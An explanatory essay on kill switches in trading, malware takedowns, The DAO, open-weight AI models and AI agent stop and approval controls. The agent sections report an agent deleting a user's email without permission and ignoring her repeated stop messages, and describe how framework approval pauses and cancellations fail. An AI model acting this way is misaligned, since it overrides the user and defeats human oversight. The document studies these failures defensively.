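A *kill switch* is a mechanism prepared in advance for stopping a system quickly, whatever the system is doing. European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls this ability essential for managing risk and keeping the market orderly.

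Article 12 also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. With such records, Knight's staff might have traced the trades to SMARS much sooner and perhaps stopped the faulty orders without interrupting the rest of the business.

A trading firm may lose control of the computer it needs to cancel its orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the FCA Handbook, therefore requires each trading venue to have its own kill switch. The venue must use it if a member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its orders, or if the orders include erroneous duplicates. A switch at the venue is more independent than one inside the firm, but the venue may not recognise the duplicates. Each child order from Power Peg, for example, was an ordinary order for an ordinary number of shares.

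Cancelling waiting orders does not undo completed trades, which caused Knight's loss, or prevent a faulty program from sending new orders a moment later. To stop a program like Power Peg, the firm also has to block new orders.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

An exchange can also pause trading for everyone, without finding out which firm or program is responsible. This happened during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell very quickly and recovered within minutes.

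The crash centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A fund was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The algorithm sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, as prices fell rapidly up to 2:45 p.m., according to the CFTC and SEC staff report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010).

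Falling prices can trigger more selling through *stop orders*, instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-Mini market, had an automatic safeguard against this called Stop Logic. *The Flash Crash*, an article in the Journal of Finance, explains that Stop Logic was designed to act when a chain of stop orders would move the E-Mini's price by more than 6 index points. The exchange's computer then stopped matching buyers with sellers for a few seconds, but traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.

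Stop Logic paused the E-Mini at 2:45:28. When trading resumed five seconds later, selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared, and prices stabilised. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with allowing the buyers to return, but it was judging its own safeguard. Slides from the SEC (2010) date the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing supports CME Group's explanation, but a single event cannot rule out that low prices would have attracted buyers anyway.

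The recovery was also incomplete. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between the best buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting near those prices. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing from the market for individual shares, where the futures pause did not apply, and some shares traded for as little as one cent.

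Five seconds is long enough for computers to submit new orders, but not for most people to understand what has happened. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that it could be too short after major news.

### Market-wide halts

The US stock market has slower and broader limits, which stop trading in all shares after a large fall. The exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of major companies fell 22.6% in a day. The New York Stock Exchange gives their history in a proposal published as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021).

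The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same point falls became smaller percentages. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but on 27 October that year a fall of only 4.54% caused the first halt. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, with the lowest trigger at 10%. The Dow fell about 9% in the flash crash, too little to cause a halt, so the exchanges lowered the triggers and based them on the S&P 500.

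Those levels are still in use, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the US regulator's website for investors, as of June 2026. All falls are measured from the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

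Each 15-minute halt can occur only once a day. A separate rule pauses trading in individual stocks whose prices move too quickly.

A limit on a system-wide total can miss a serious fault in one part of the system. Market-wide halts, for example, would not have helped Knight, because its software was buying some stocks and selling others, and the index did not fall far enough to trigger a halt.

The halts also depend partly on people. In March 2020, the 7% trigger stopped the stock market four times. Each time, CME staff learned of the halt on a conference call and stopped the related futures by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in those gaps. The index calculation is another weak point. Three data centres calculate the S&P 500, but in 2021 the same company ran all of them, and there was no fully independent backup.

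### Do halts calm trading or hasten it?

A halt gives investors time to check the news and find buyers. But if they expect one, they may hurry to sell before it begins, which would push prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The halts of October 1997 gave some support to this idea. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after a 30-minute halt, and the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Many people in the industry later believed that the second trigger had added to the selling because it was close and would end trading for the day. The SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) concluded that the triggers were much too low. An advisory subcommittee raised the same concern about nearby triggers in 2016, citing evidence from China that selling had intensified as the market approached a 7% limit.

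The evidence from 2020 is more favourable. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) studied the four halts that March:

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

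Prices moved sharply from second to second on these days, but soon after trading resumed the swings shrank to about the size seen on other days in that turbulent period. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes after the halt ended. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It also found no sign of a magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling after each halt but never reached the 13% trigger.

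This evidence is weaker than it seems. The group was made up of representatives of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from financial firms, so it was largely assessing its members' own rules. Nobody knows how the market would have behaved on those days without a halt. Where the index ended up also doesn't show whether investors rushed to sell as the fall approached 7%.

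Three of the four halts are a poor test of whether traders withdraw in anticipation of a halt. They came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen to their overnight limit, and on 16 March the market reached the trigger in about one second. The market approached the trigger gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. A few minutes before that halt, the number of shares offered or wanted at the best prices was still similar to January's level in most groups of stocks. This suggests that traders were not withdrawing in anticipation, but it is only one case.

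Pauses in individual securities provide more cases but are hard to interpret. On 24 August 2015, another day of extreme price movements, exchange-traded funds with more pauses also had wider gaps between buying and selling prices, according to an analysis that SEC staff discuss. The pauses may have made trading harder, or they may have resulted from trading that was already difficult.

The distance between the triggers may matter. In 1997, the market reached the second trigger after falling less than 3 percentage points further, and the second halt lasted until the next day. The present rules leave 6 points between the first two triggers, and both halts last only 15 minutes, so investors have less reason to rush. They would have more reason to rush near the 20% trigger, which ends trading for the day, but the working group had no data on that trigger and drew no conclusion about it.

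## WannaCry, Emotet and The DAO: software running on many people's machines

A stock exchange can pause trading because every order passes through its own computers. Nobody has that kind of control over a program that runs on hundreds of thousands of machines with different owners. Each owner can end the program on their own machine, as the operator of the Linux server did, but most owners of infected computers don't know it is there. Other people may know about the program they are running and want to keep running it.

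### WannaCry and the unregistered address

WannaCry was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It was also *ransomware*, which encrypts the files on a machine and demands payment for the key. The attack began at about 8 a.m. UTC on 12 May 2017. It shut down computer systems in British hospitals, which had to cancel major operations, according to Hackaday's *Global Cyber Attack Halted* (2017).

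Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, came back from lunch about five and a half hours after the attack began. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how he ran a copy of WannaCry on an isolated test machine, noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered the address. This was routine for him. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year and pointed them at a *sinkhole*, a server that records which infected machines contact it. These records show how large an outbreak is and help to warn the victims.

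Hutchins did not know that this address also controlled whether the worm ran. When WannaCry started on a machine, it tried to connect to the address. If the connection succeeded, the worm exited. Otherwise, it encrypted the files and tried to spread. The connection normally failed until Hutchins registered the address.

Hutchins did not learn until the evening what registering the address had done. An analyst at another firm could not get the same copy of the worm to run. One of Hutchins's employees read the code and told him that registering the address had started the encryption, while a researcher named Darien Huss had posted that it prevented it. Hutchins ran the worm twice to settle the question. It did nothing when the address answered, but encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection.

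A successful connection to the address only made WannaCry exit. Owners of machines it had already encrypted still needed the key. The security flaw that had let the worm in also remained, so a protected machine was still open to any other program that used it.

The protection also lasted only while the worm could get an answer. Unlike an ordinary kill switch, which has to work once, this one had to keep working for as long as copies of WannaCry were in circulation. A company that blocked the address as suspicious, usually a sensible precaution, would have removed the protection from its own machines. Hutchins's servers came close to their maximum load that afternoon, partly because another botnet was using up the bandwidth. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure that nobody mistook the servers for the criminals' equipment.

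The reason for the check is uncertain. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions several theories, including that the worm's creators wanted a kill switch of their own. Hutchins thinks the check was a badly designed attempt to avoid being studied. Some isolated environments that researchers use answer every request for a web address, even one that doesn't exist. An answer from an unregistered address would therefore suggest that a researcher was watching, and the worm would exit to hide its behaviour. When Hutchins registered the address, every copy that could reach it got an answer and exited.

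Virus Bulletin argues that somebody was always going to register the address, because researchers do this all the time. If so, the luck was mostly that the code contained the check. Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove it and try again. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that by 15 May a new version was using a different address. Check Point registered that one too, and soon received about one connection a second. A version without any check would have left defenders with nothing to register, so Hutchins urged everyone to install the security updates.

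### Emotet and its own update system

Defenders had many more options against Emotet, because its operators could send new software to infected machines at any time. Emotet was a *botnet*, a network of infected computers under common control. Its operators sold access to other criminals, who installed ransomware or programs that stole bank details. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

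The operators used several hundred servers around the world, partly so that the network would survive if police seized some of them. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took control of the servers together, and Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes this as taking the network down "from the inside". The clean-up then used Emotet's normal update process:

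1. On about 26 January, police outside the United States replaced the Emotet file on servers in their own country with a version they had written. Press reports identified them as Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA.
2. Infected computers downloaded the new file in an update that Emotet's programmers had already scheduled.
3. The new version contacted only police servers, so the operators could no longer send it commands.
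4. On 25 April, it removed itself.

The police could apparently have removed Emotet at once, but they delayed the removal by three months. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, suggest that the delay gave system administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections. The removal could wait because cutting off the operators in January had already stopped the immediate danger.

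The removal code deleted the settings that made Windows start Emotet, tried and failed to move the program file, and then exited, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The file stayed on the disk, but no setting remained that would start it.

It also left in place any other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet, so a computer cleared of Emotet in April could still have a program that stole passwords. Nor could it undo earlier damage. In 2017, Emotet had disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused losses of more than $1.4 million.

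The stop did not last, either. In November 2021, researchers found new Emotet infections controlled from new servers. The police had removed the existing copies and taken over the old command channel, but people who still had the source code could rebuild the program.

### PlugX and the court warrants

PlugX is malware for spying on and controlling other people's computers. According to American court documents, the Chinese government paid a hacking group to develop one version of it. Copies of a variant that could spread by USB drive all contacted a single internet address, which two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over in September 2023. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that hundreds of thousands of different internet addresses contacted the researchers' server in the first weeks. The hackers seemed to have abandoned the network, but the infected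 machines would still run commands from anyone who held the address or could intercept the traffic.

Sekoia could have cleaned the machines itself with PlugX's built-in command to delete itself. Its researchers also worked out a more complex method that would clean any USB drive plugged in. SecurityWeek points out that neither method could reach an unplugged drive or a computer with no network connection. The company decided not to send commands to other people's computers on its own authority. It offered each country "sovereign disinfection", in which national authorities would receive data on infections in their territory and decide whether to remove them, as described in Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*.

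Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the data and 22 expressed interest in active removal. Only ten had the legal arrangements and carried it out, mostly with the simple self-delete command. They sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. That is almost eleven per address, presumably because several computers can share an address and some needed more than one attempt. For the same reason, the exact number of machines cleaned is unknown.

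In the United States, the FBI first tested the commands and found that they did not affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect the contents of its files. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024. American judges can normally authorise searches only in their own districts, but since December 2016 a rule of criminal procedure has let one judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement that month. Internet providers were to tell the owners about the operation.

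### Changing other people's machines without asking

The owners of these computers had not agreed to the clean-up, and most heard about it afterwards, if at all. The usual defence is that asking first doesn't work. Owners rarely know their machines are infected, the authorities often have only an internet address, and a warning to the owner may tip off the hackers. Other people also have an interest in the clean-up, because an infected machine can harm them.

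The main practical objection is that outsiders cannot know what every machine is doing. A command that works on a hundred test computers may still crash an old one that runs hospital equipment, and the owner would not know why. This objection is weaker against a self-delete command already built into the malware than against new code, which helps explain why most countries chose the self-delete command for PlugX even though it left USB drives infected.

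There is also the legal question of who may do this. *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr* (Boll, Gärtner and colleagues, 2024), a German legal analysis, points out that defenders often have to use the same techniques as criminals and therefore risk prosecution themselves. For Emotet, the American affidavit specified that foreign police, not FBI agents, had replaced the file on a server overseas. But the file ended up on computers in the United States, so the server's location answers only part of the legal question. The PlugX warrants are a firmer basis because a judge had to approve the change to the victims' machines beforehand.

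The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a German government bill of 22 June 2026, would let federal police delete or change attack-related data on other people's systems without the owners' knowledge. If an intervention could expose data on private devices, the federal border and railway police could carry it out only in urgent danger, such as a threat to life or to the computers of a large number of people. They would need a court order. In an emergency, senior officers could act first, but a court would have to confirm the order within three days. The police would have to reverse their changes afterwards where possible.

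Critics also have objections unrelated to consent. The German Informatics Society's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf Cyberabwehr*, which responds to an earlier draft of the bill, argues that an agency with offensive capabilities has a conflict of aims, because it can't credibly press for security holes to be closed. The Bundestag motion *Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr* calls the powers a massive intrusion that goes beyond what the constitution allows. The society's objection applies mainly when police break into systems through unknown flaws. It is much weaker when they only use a command channel that criminals have already built, as with Emotet and PlugX, but the bill also covers other cases.

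### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016, investors paid in about 12 million ether, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence and worth about $150 million. They would vote on what to fund, and the contract would carry out the result. Starting on 17 June, an attacker used an error in the contract's code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, far more than their share.

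Everyone could watch this happen in the public record, so it was detected quickly. But the contract had no owner who could stop it. Its programmers had no special access once it was running, and the investors could change its behaviour only by a vote, which took at least two weeks. The computers that ran Ethereum were working correctly and did not revert the withdrawals, which had stayed within their gas limits.

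But the attacker could not spend the money right away, because withdrawals of this type went into a new fund with the same rules as the old one. Those rules blocked payments out of the fund for 27 days, with further waiting periods after that. The designers had meant the delay for investors who wanted to leave and set up their own fund, but it also gave everyone else time to respond. Within days, a group of volunteers used the same error to move most of the remaining ether to safety before other attackers could take it.

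The first plan was to freeze the stolen ether. Ethereum's *miners*, whose computers did the work that validators do now, would reject any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its offshoots. Shortly before this took effect, researchers noticed that miners could not reliably tell whether a transaction would withdraw this money without running it, and that a rejected transaction would pay no fee. Anyone could therefore have avoided the gas charge and kept the miners busy with long computations that ended in a forbidden step. The developers dropped the plan.

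They then proposed a new version of the Ethereum software that would make a one-time exception to the normal rules and change the record of who held the ether. At block 1,920,000, it would move about 12 million ether from The DAO and its offshoots to a new contract, where investors could claim their money back. The theft would stay in the history, but the attacker would no longer have the ether. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% were in favour, although holders of only a small fraction of all ether took part.

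No one could impose the new version, so each person who ran an Ethereum computer had to decide whether to install it. The change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack, and miners with about 85% of the computing power followed it. The rest kept the old rules, so from that block onwards there were two separate records with a common past. The majority's record kept the name Ethereum, and the other, on which the attacker still had the 3.6 million coins, became Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same number of coins on both.

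The minority argued that investors had accepted the contract's code as the terms, and that a record is worth little if a majority can rewrite it after an outcome they dislike. A government or a large investor, they warned, might ask for the next exception. Supporters of the change replied that the code had plainly failed to do what everyone had understood it to do, and that a theft on this scale put the whole project at risk. The rescue was only possible because the ether had not moved. If the attacker had been able to sell it in the first week, the same change would have taken coins from the people who bought them, and miners would have been much harder to persuade.

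### A dependency, a command channel and an agreement

Each of these stops relied on something different, and each could fail in its own way.

| Program | What the stop relied on | What could defeat it | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | A check in the worm's own code | A new version without the check, or a blocked connection | Encrypted files and unpatched machines |
| Emotet | Captured servers and the malware's update system | New servers and new infections | Other malware on the same machines |
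| PlugX | A captured address and a self-delete command | No network connection | Infected USB drives that were not plugged in |
| The DAO | Agreement among the people running Ethereum | Too many people refusing, or the money moving first | The old record, with the attacker's coins |

Defenders could stop WannaCry, Emotet and PlugX without any action from the machines' owners, because the programs connected to an address that defenders could control. Such a stop can be very fast, but it lasts only as long as the program keeps making contact. The DAO's rescuers had no such address and had to persuade people instead, which took more than a month.

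### AI models that anyone can download

A company that runs an AI model only on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy of the model. Weights can also leak. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove material that helped people obtain the weights, but they kept circulating.

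Stopping a copy of a model the way WannaCry was stopped would require the copy to depend on something outside it. Model weights are only data and don't make network connections. The developer could supply a program that checks an address before loading them, but users can remove the check or load the weights with a different program. Someone changed the address in WannaCry within three days, and changing a check in software on one's own computer is usually no harder.

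The Emotet method fails for a similar reason. Unlike Emotet's copies, a downloaded model normally doesn't check for updates. If the developer publishes a version that corrects a dangerous fault, it reaches only the people who choose to install it, and anyone who wants the fault can keep the old version. Many people use published models through hosting companies, which can withdraw a model from all their customers, but its weights would still be on other people's disks.

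The remaining option is agreement, which is harder to use against a model than it was against the stolen ether. Ethereum's majority could make the stolen ether useless on its own record because a coin has value only if other people accept it. A model works whether or not other people accept it. If 99% of the people who have a copy delete it, the remaining copies work as well as before, and their owners can make more. Eliminating a model by agreement therefore requires nearly everyone to take part, not just the large majority needed to stop using a currency's old record.

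A particular copy can still be stopped while it runs. A large model needs expensive processors, and an agent built on it may also need a rented server, a payment account or access to other companies' services. The firms that provide these can cut it off. The FBI similarly asked hosting providers to deal with servers that Emotet's operators were using. This approach is slower and less certain than a single switch, and it does little to stop a small model on somebody's laptop.

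The decision to publish a model is therefore the developer's last reliable control over it. Before publication, the developer can test the model, offer it for a time only through its own servers, and withdraw it if users discover something dangerous. Afterwards, faster detection helps people defend themselves, but the developer cannot recall the copies. Supporters of open models see this permanence as an advantage, because a hospital or university that runs its own copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or shuts down the wrong model by mistake.

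## Stop and approval buttons in AI agent software

People usually stop an AI agent with a chat message or a button in the agent's own software, even when they own the computer it runs on. These controls often do less than their names suggest, because an agent has several parts and a control may act on only one of them.

### The agent loop

A language model turns text into more text, so by itself it cannot delete a file or send an email. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that carries out the actions the model asks for. It also keeps the record of the session and controls access to files, commands and the network, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActPlane*. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox:

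1. The harness sends the model the user's request, any standing instructions and a list of *tools*, the actions it can carry out.
2. The model produces text that asks for an action, such as a search for the newest 20 emails.
3. The harness runs the search with the access the user has given it.
4. The harness adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer that asks for no further action, or until something ends the run.

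A person can interrupt this loop in three ways. The first is to tell the agent to stop, which adds a message to the text that the model receives. The message has no effect until the harness next calls the model, and it works only if the model then stops requesting actions. The model can ignore the message, as a Linux program can ignore SIGTERM. A programmer can find out how a program handles SIGTERM by reading its code, but nobody can reliably inspect a model to find out how it will respond to a stop message.

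Ending the harness stops the agent regardless of what the model would have done next, because nothing is left to carry out the model's requests. However, a command the harness has already started may keep running as an orphaned process, as on the Linux server.

Blocking the agent's actions from outside leaves both the model and the harness running. For example, if an email provider revokes the agent's access, the model can keep generating commands to delete emails and the harness can keep sending them, but the provider will reject them.

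### An agent that went on deleting email

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox without permission and had continued when she told it to stop. OpenClaw is a harness that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. Yue's agent was running on a Mac mini, and she was using her phone.

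The agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue added this inbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. Willison (2026), who reproduced her posts on his blog, describes a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

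Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended all the agent's processes there. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which the agent reported trashing or archiving hundreds of emails. Yue noticed the problem as it happened, but stopping it took more than three minutes because the control that worked was in another room. Gmail normally keeps deleted email in its trash for 30 days, so the damage was easier to undo than if the agent had been sending email.

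Yue blamed *compaction* for the loss of her original instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces earlier text with a shorter version. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she hadn't found the whole cause. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

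Her three later messages were new, so compaction does not explain why they failed. OpenClaw had a working stop command, but she had not used its exact wording. Someone replying to her on X, quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026), pointed out that the single word "stop" would have ended the run. The harness ends the run itself if the whole message matches a phrase on its stop list. It passes other messages to the model, by default at the model's next turn. Users type both kinds of message in the same chat box, and may not know whether a message will end the run directly or go to the model.

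The developers soon made the list longer. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), and the later help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists all three of Yue's messages. A message such as "please stop deleting my email" is still not on the list. Strict matching is useful because someone who writes "stop when you get to January" wants the agent to continue until then. According to the help page, users can end a background process that the agent has started by asking the agent to run a command that kills it, so this stop again depends on the model.

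The evidence for the incident is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. The new stop phrases are consistent with her account, but the developers may have added them just in response to her post. Nobody has published logs that would confirm the explanation about compaction.

Afterwards, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file requiring approval for bulk operations. This may help, but the rule is still text, so it works only if the model follows it. Yue could have prevented the deletions more reliably by giving the agent read-only access to her email.

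### A reported stop that leaves a process running

Stopping a task through the harness can also fail. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that a task reported as stopped can leave a process running, which the user then has no reason to look for. The agent's software identifies each task by a wrapper around the process, and the wrapper can end while the process continues. A Linux control group would avoid this because it covers a process and all its descendants.

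They also looked for agent equivalents of 116 mechanisms described in operating systems textbooks. Only 11 had a true equivalent and 65 were missing, including most kinds of protection. The count weights every mechanism equally, and an agent may not need its own version of each, since it runs on an operating system that already has them. But the operating system normally treats the agent and everything it starts as the same user, so it won't keep the agent's tasks separate from each other unless somebody sets that up.

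### The four promises

Developers often build harnesses with a *framework*, a library that supplies the loop and functions for approving, pausing and cancelling work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July, tested whether these functions do what their names imply. He examined six frameworks against four promises:

- **Approval.** While the agent waits for a person's decision, no action covered by the pause takes place.
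- **Rejection.** An action that the person rejects never takes place.
- **Resumption.** Each action takes place at most once, even if the agent pauses and resumes.
- **Cancellation or timeout.** After the software has reported a stop, nothing further from that run takes effect.

No framework's makers formally promise all of this. Khan inferred the promises from function names, documentation and advice to developers. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing execution of the "graph", which suggests that the whole run pauses, not just one branch.

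Khan's basic tests were small programs that ran a fixed sequence of steps without an AI model, so the results depended only on the framework. A tool wrote a line to a log when its action became irreversible, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. None of the six frameworks worked entirely as promised.

| Framework | Does an action beside a paused one go through? | Does resuming repeat an action? | Can an action land after cancellation? | What happens at a timeout? |
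|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | The action can land afterwards |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No failure found |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | The action can land afterwards |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No failure found; it refuses timeouts it cannot enforce |
| CrewAI | It has no approval step before actions | No result | Yes | The error appears only after the action has landed |
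| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | The action can land afterwards |

The five frameworks that failed the approval test represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a version of LangGraph for another programming language. CrewAI asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run. The two Python frameworks that took actions after a timeout had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

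LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes by running the paused step again from the beginning. If a step charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to ship the goods, approving the shipment charges the card again. Three other frameworks save the completed work and don't repeat it.

Whether cancellation stopped a tool depended on how the tool ran, which a user would never see. In Python, several frameworks stopped tools that regularly handed control back to the framework, but not tools that ran on a separate *thread*, a second sequence of instructions within the same process. The caller received confirmation that the tool on the separate thread had been cancelled, but the tool kept running until it finished its work.

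### An email sent during the pause

Khan considers the failure of the approval step the most serious. A model can issue several actions at once, and frameworks often run them on parallel branches to save time. A request for approval pauses only its own branch, so the other branches keep running.

For example, a shop might use an agent to answer complaints. The developer requires approval for refunds but not for emails, assuming that the agent won't send anything while it is paused. The times below are invented.

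| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The model asks for two actions together: refund a customer $400, and email her that the refund is on its way. |
| 10:00:00.1 | The framework starts both branches. The refund branch reaches the approval step and pauses. |
| 10:00:00.3 | The email branch hands the email to the mail server. |
| 10:00:00.4 | The framework reports that the agent is paused, and the request appears on the manager's screen. |
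| 10:00:40 | The manager rejects the refund, and no money moves. |
| 10:05:00 | The customer reads an email promising her $400. |

The framework requested the manager's decision only after the email had been sent, so even an immediate rejection would have been too late. Khan confirmed this order with a tool that sent a real message to a server on his own computer. The message arrived 512 milliseconds before his program delivered the rejection.

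He also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. LangGraph held back the 363 actions that came after the approval step on the same branch and the 331 it had scheduled for later steps.

A framework could avoid the problem by making every other action in the step wait for the decision, but this would slow the agent down. Otherwise, something outside the step's schedule has to check each action just before it happens.

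### How often models trigger the failure

The failure can occur only when a model asks for a sensitive action together with something else. Khan gave five models ten tasks he had written, 100 times each, and counted the plans that combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, producing such plans in 14% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4% of its runs, and Llama 3.3 in 8% of the runs Khan could classify. A version of Gemini did so in 2% of its runs and a version of DeepSeek in none, both tested through their makers' own services. The rates varied greatly by task, and GPT-4o's was 75% on one clean-up task.

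Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three tasks that tended to produce these plans. An action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The failure occurred in every run in which a model produced the triggering plan. Similar tests with GPT-4o on two other frameworks produced 121 and 143 failures, each in 300 runs.

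The figure of 215 in 1,200, about 18%, is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks and his workflow determined what happened to each plan. Whenever a model produced the triggering plan, the workflow put the approval step on one branch and the sensitive action on another. The results from the random workflows suggest that LangGraph would have held the action back if a developer had put the approval step directly before it. The live runs show that a real model's output can trigger the failure in a badly arranged workflow, but they don't measure how many real workflows are arranged that way.

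Khan also examined a set of customer service tasks written by other researchers. He found 71 batches of requests that included an action needing approval, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o combined two actions with real consequences in 9 of its 52 batches, which is closer to the email example. When Khan wrote tasks that called for two such actions, like installing new software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o asked for both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o was more than two years old by then, and newer models may behave differently.

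Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly of repeated or uncancelled work. None came from a user whose action had gone through during an approval pause. He suggests that people may not notice this, because they don't learn that the action had already happened when they rejected it.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. The tool sends the identity of the run and of the action, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

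1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the email example, both tools would send requests to SoundGate at about 10:00:00.1. If the developer had marked both actions as needing approval, SoundGate would hold both, the manager could reject both, and the customer would receive nothing. If the developer had marked only the refund, SoundGate would release the email immediately. Someone still has to work out which actions are sensitive. A developer who had recognised that the email was sensitive could also have added an approval step for it in the framework, although several of the public reports describe errors when two approvals are pending at the same time.

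SoundGate reduced the number of failures in the live runs from 215 to zero and blocked every failure Khan had measured on the six frameworks. It added about a millisecond to each action that changed something. But it cannot recall an action it has already released, even if a cancellation arrives a moment later.

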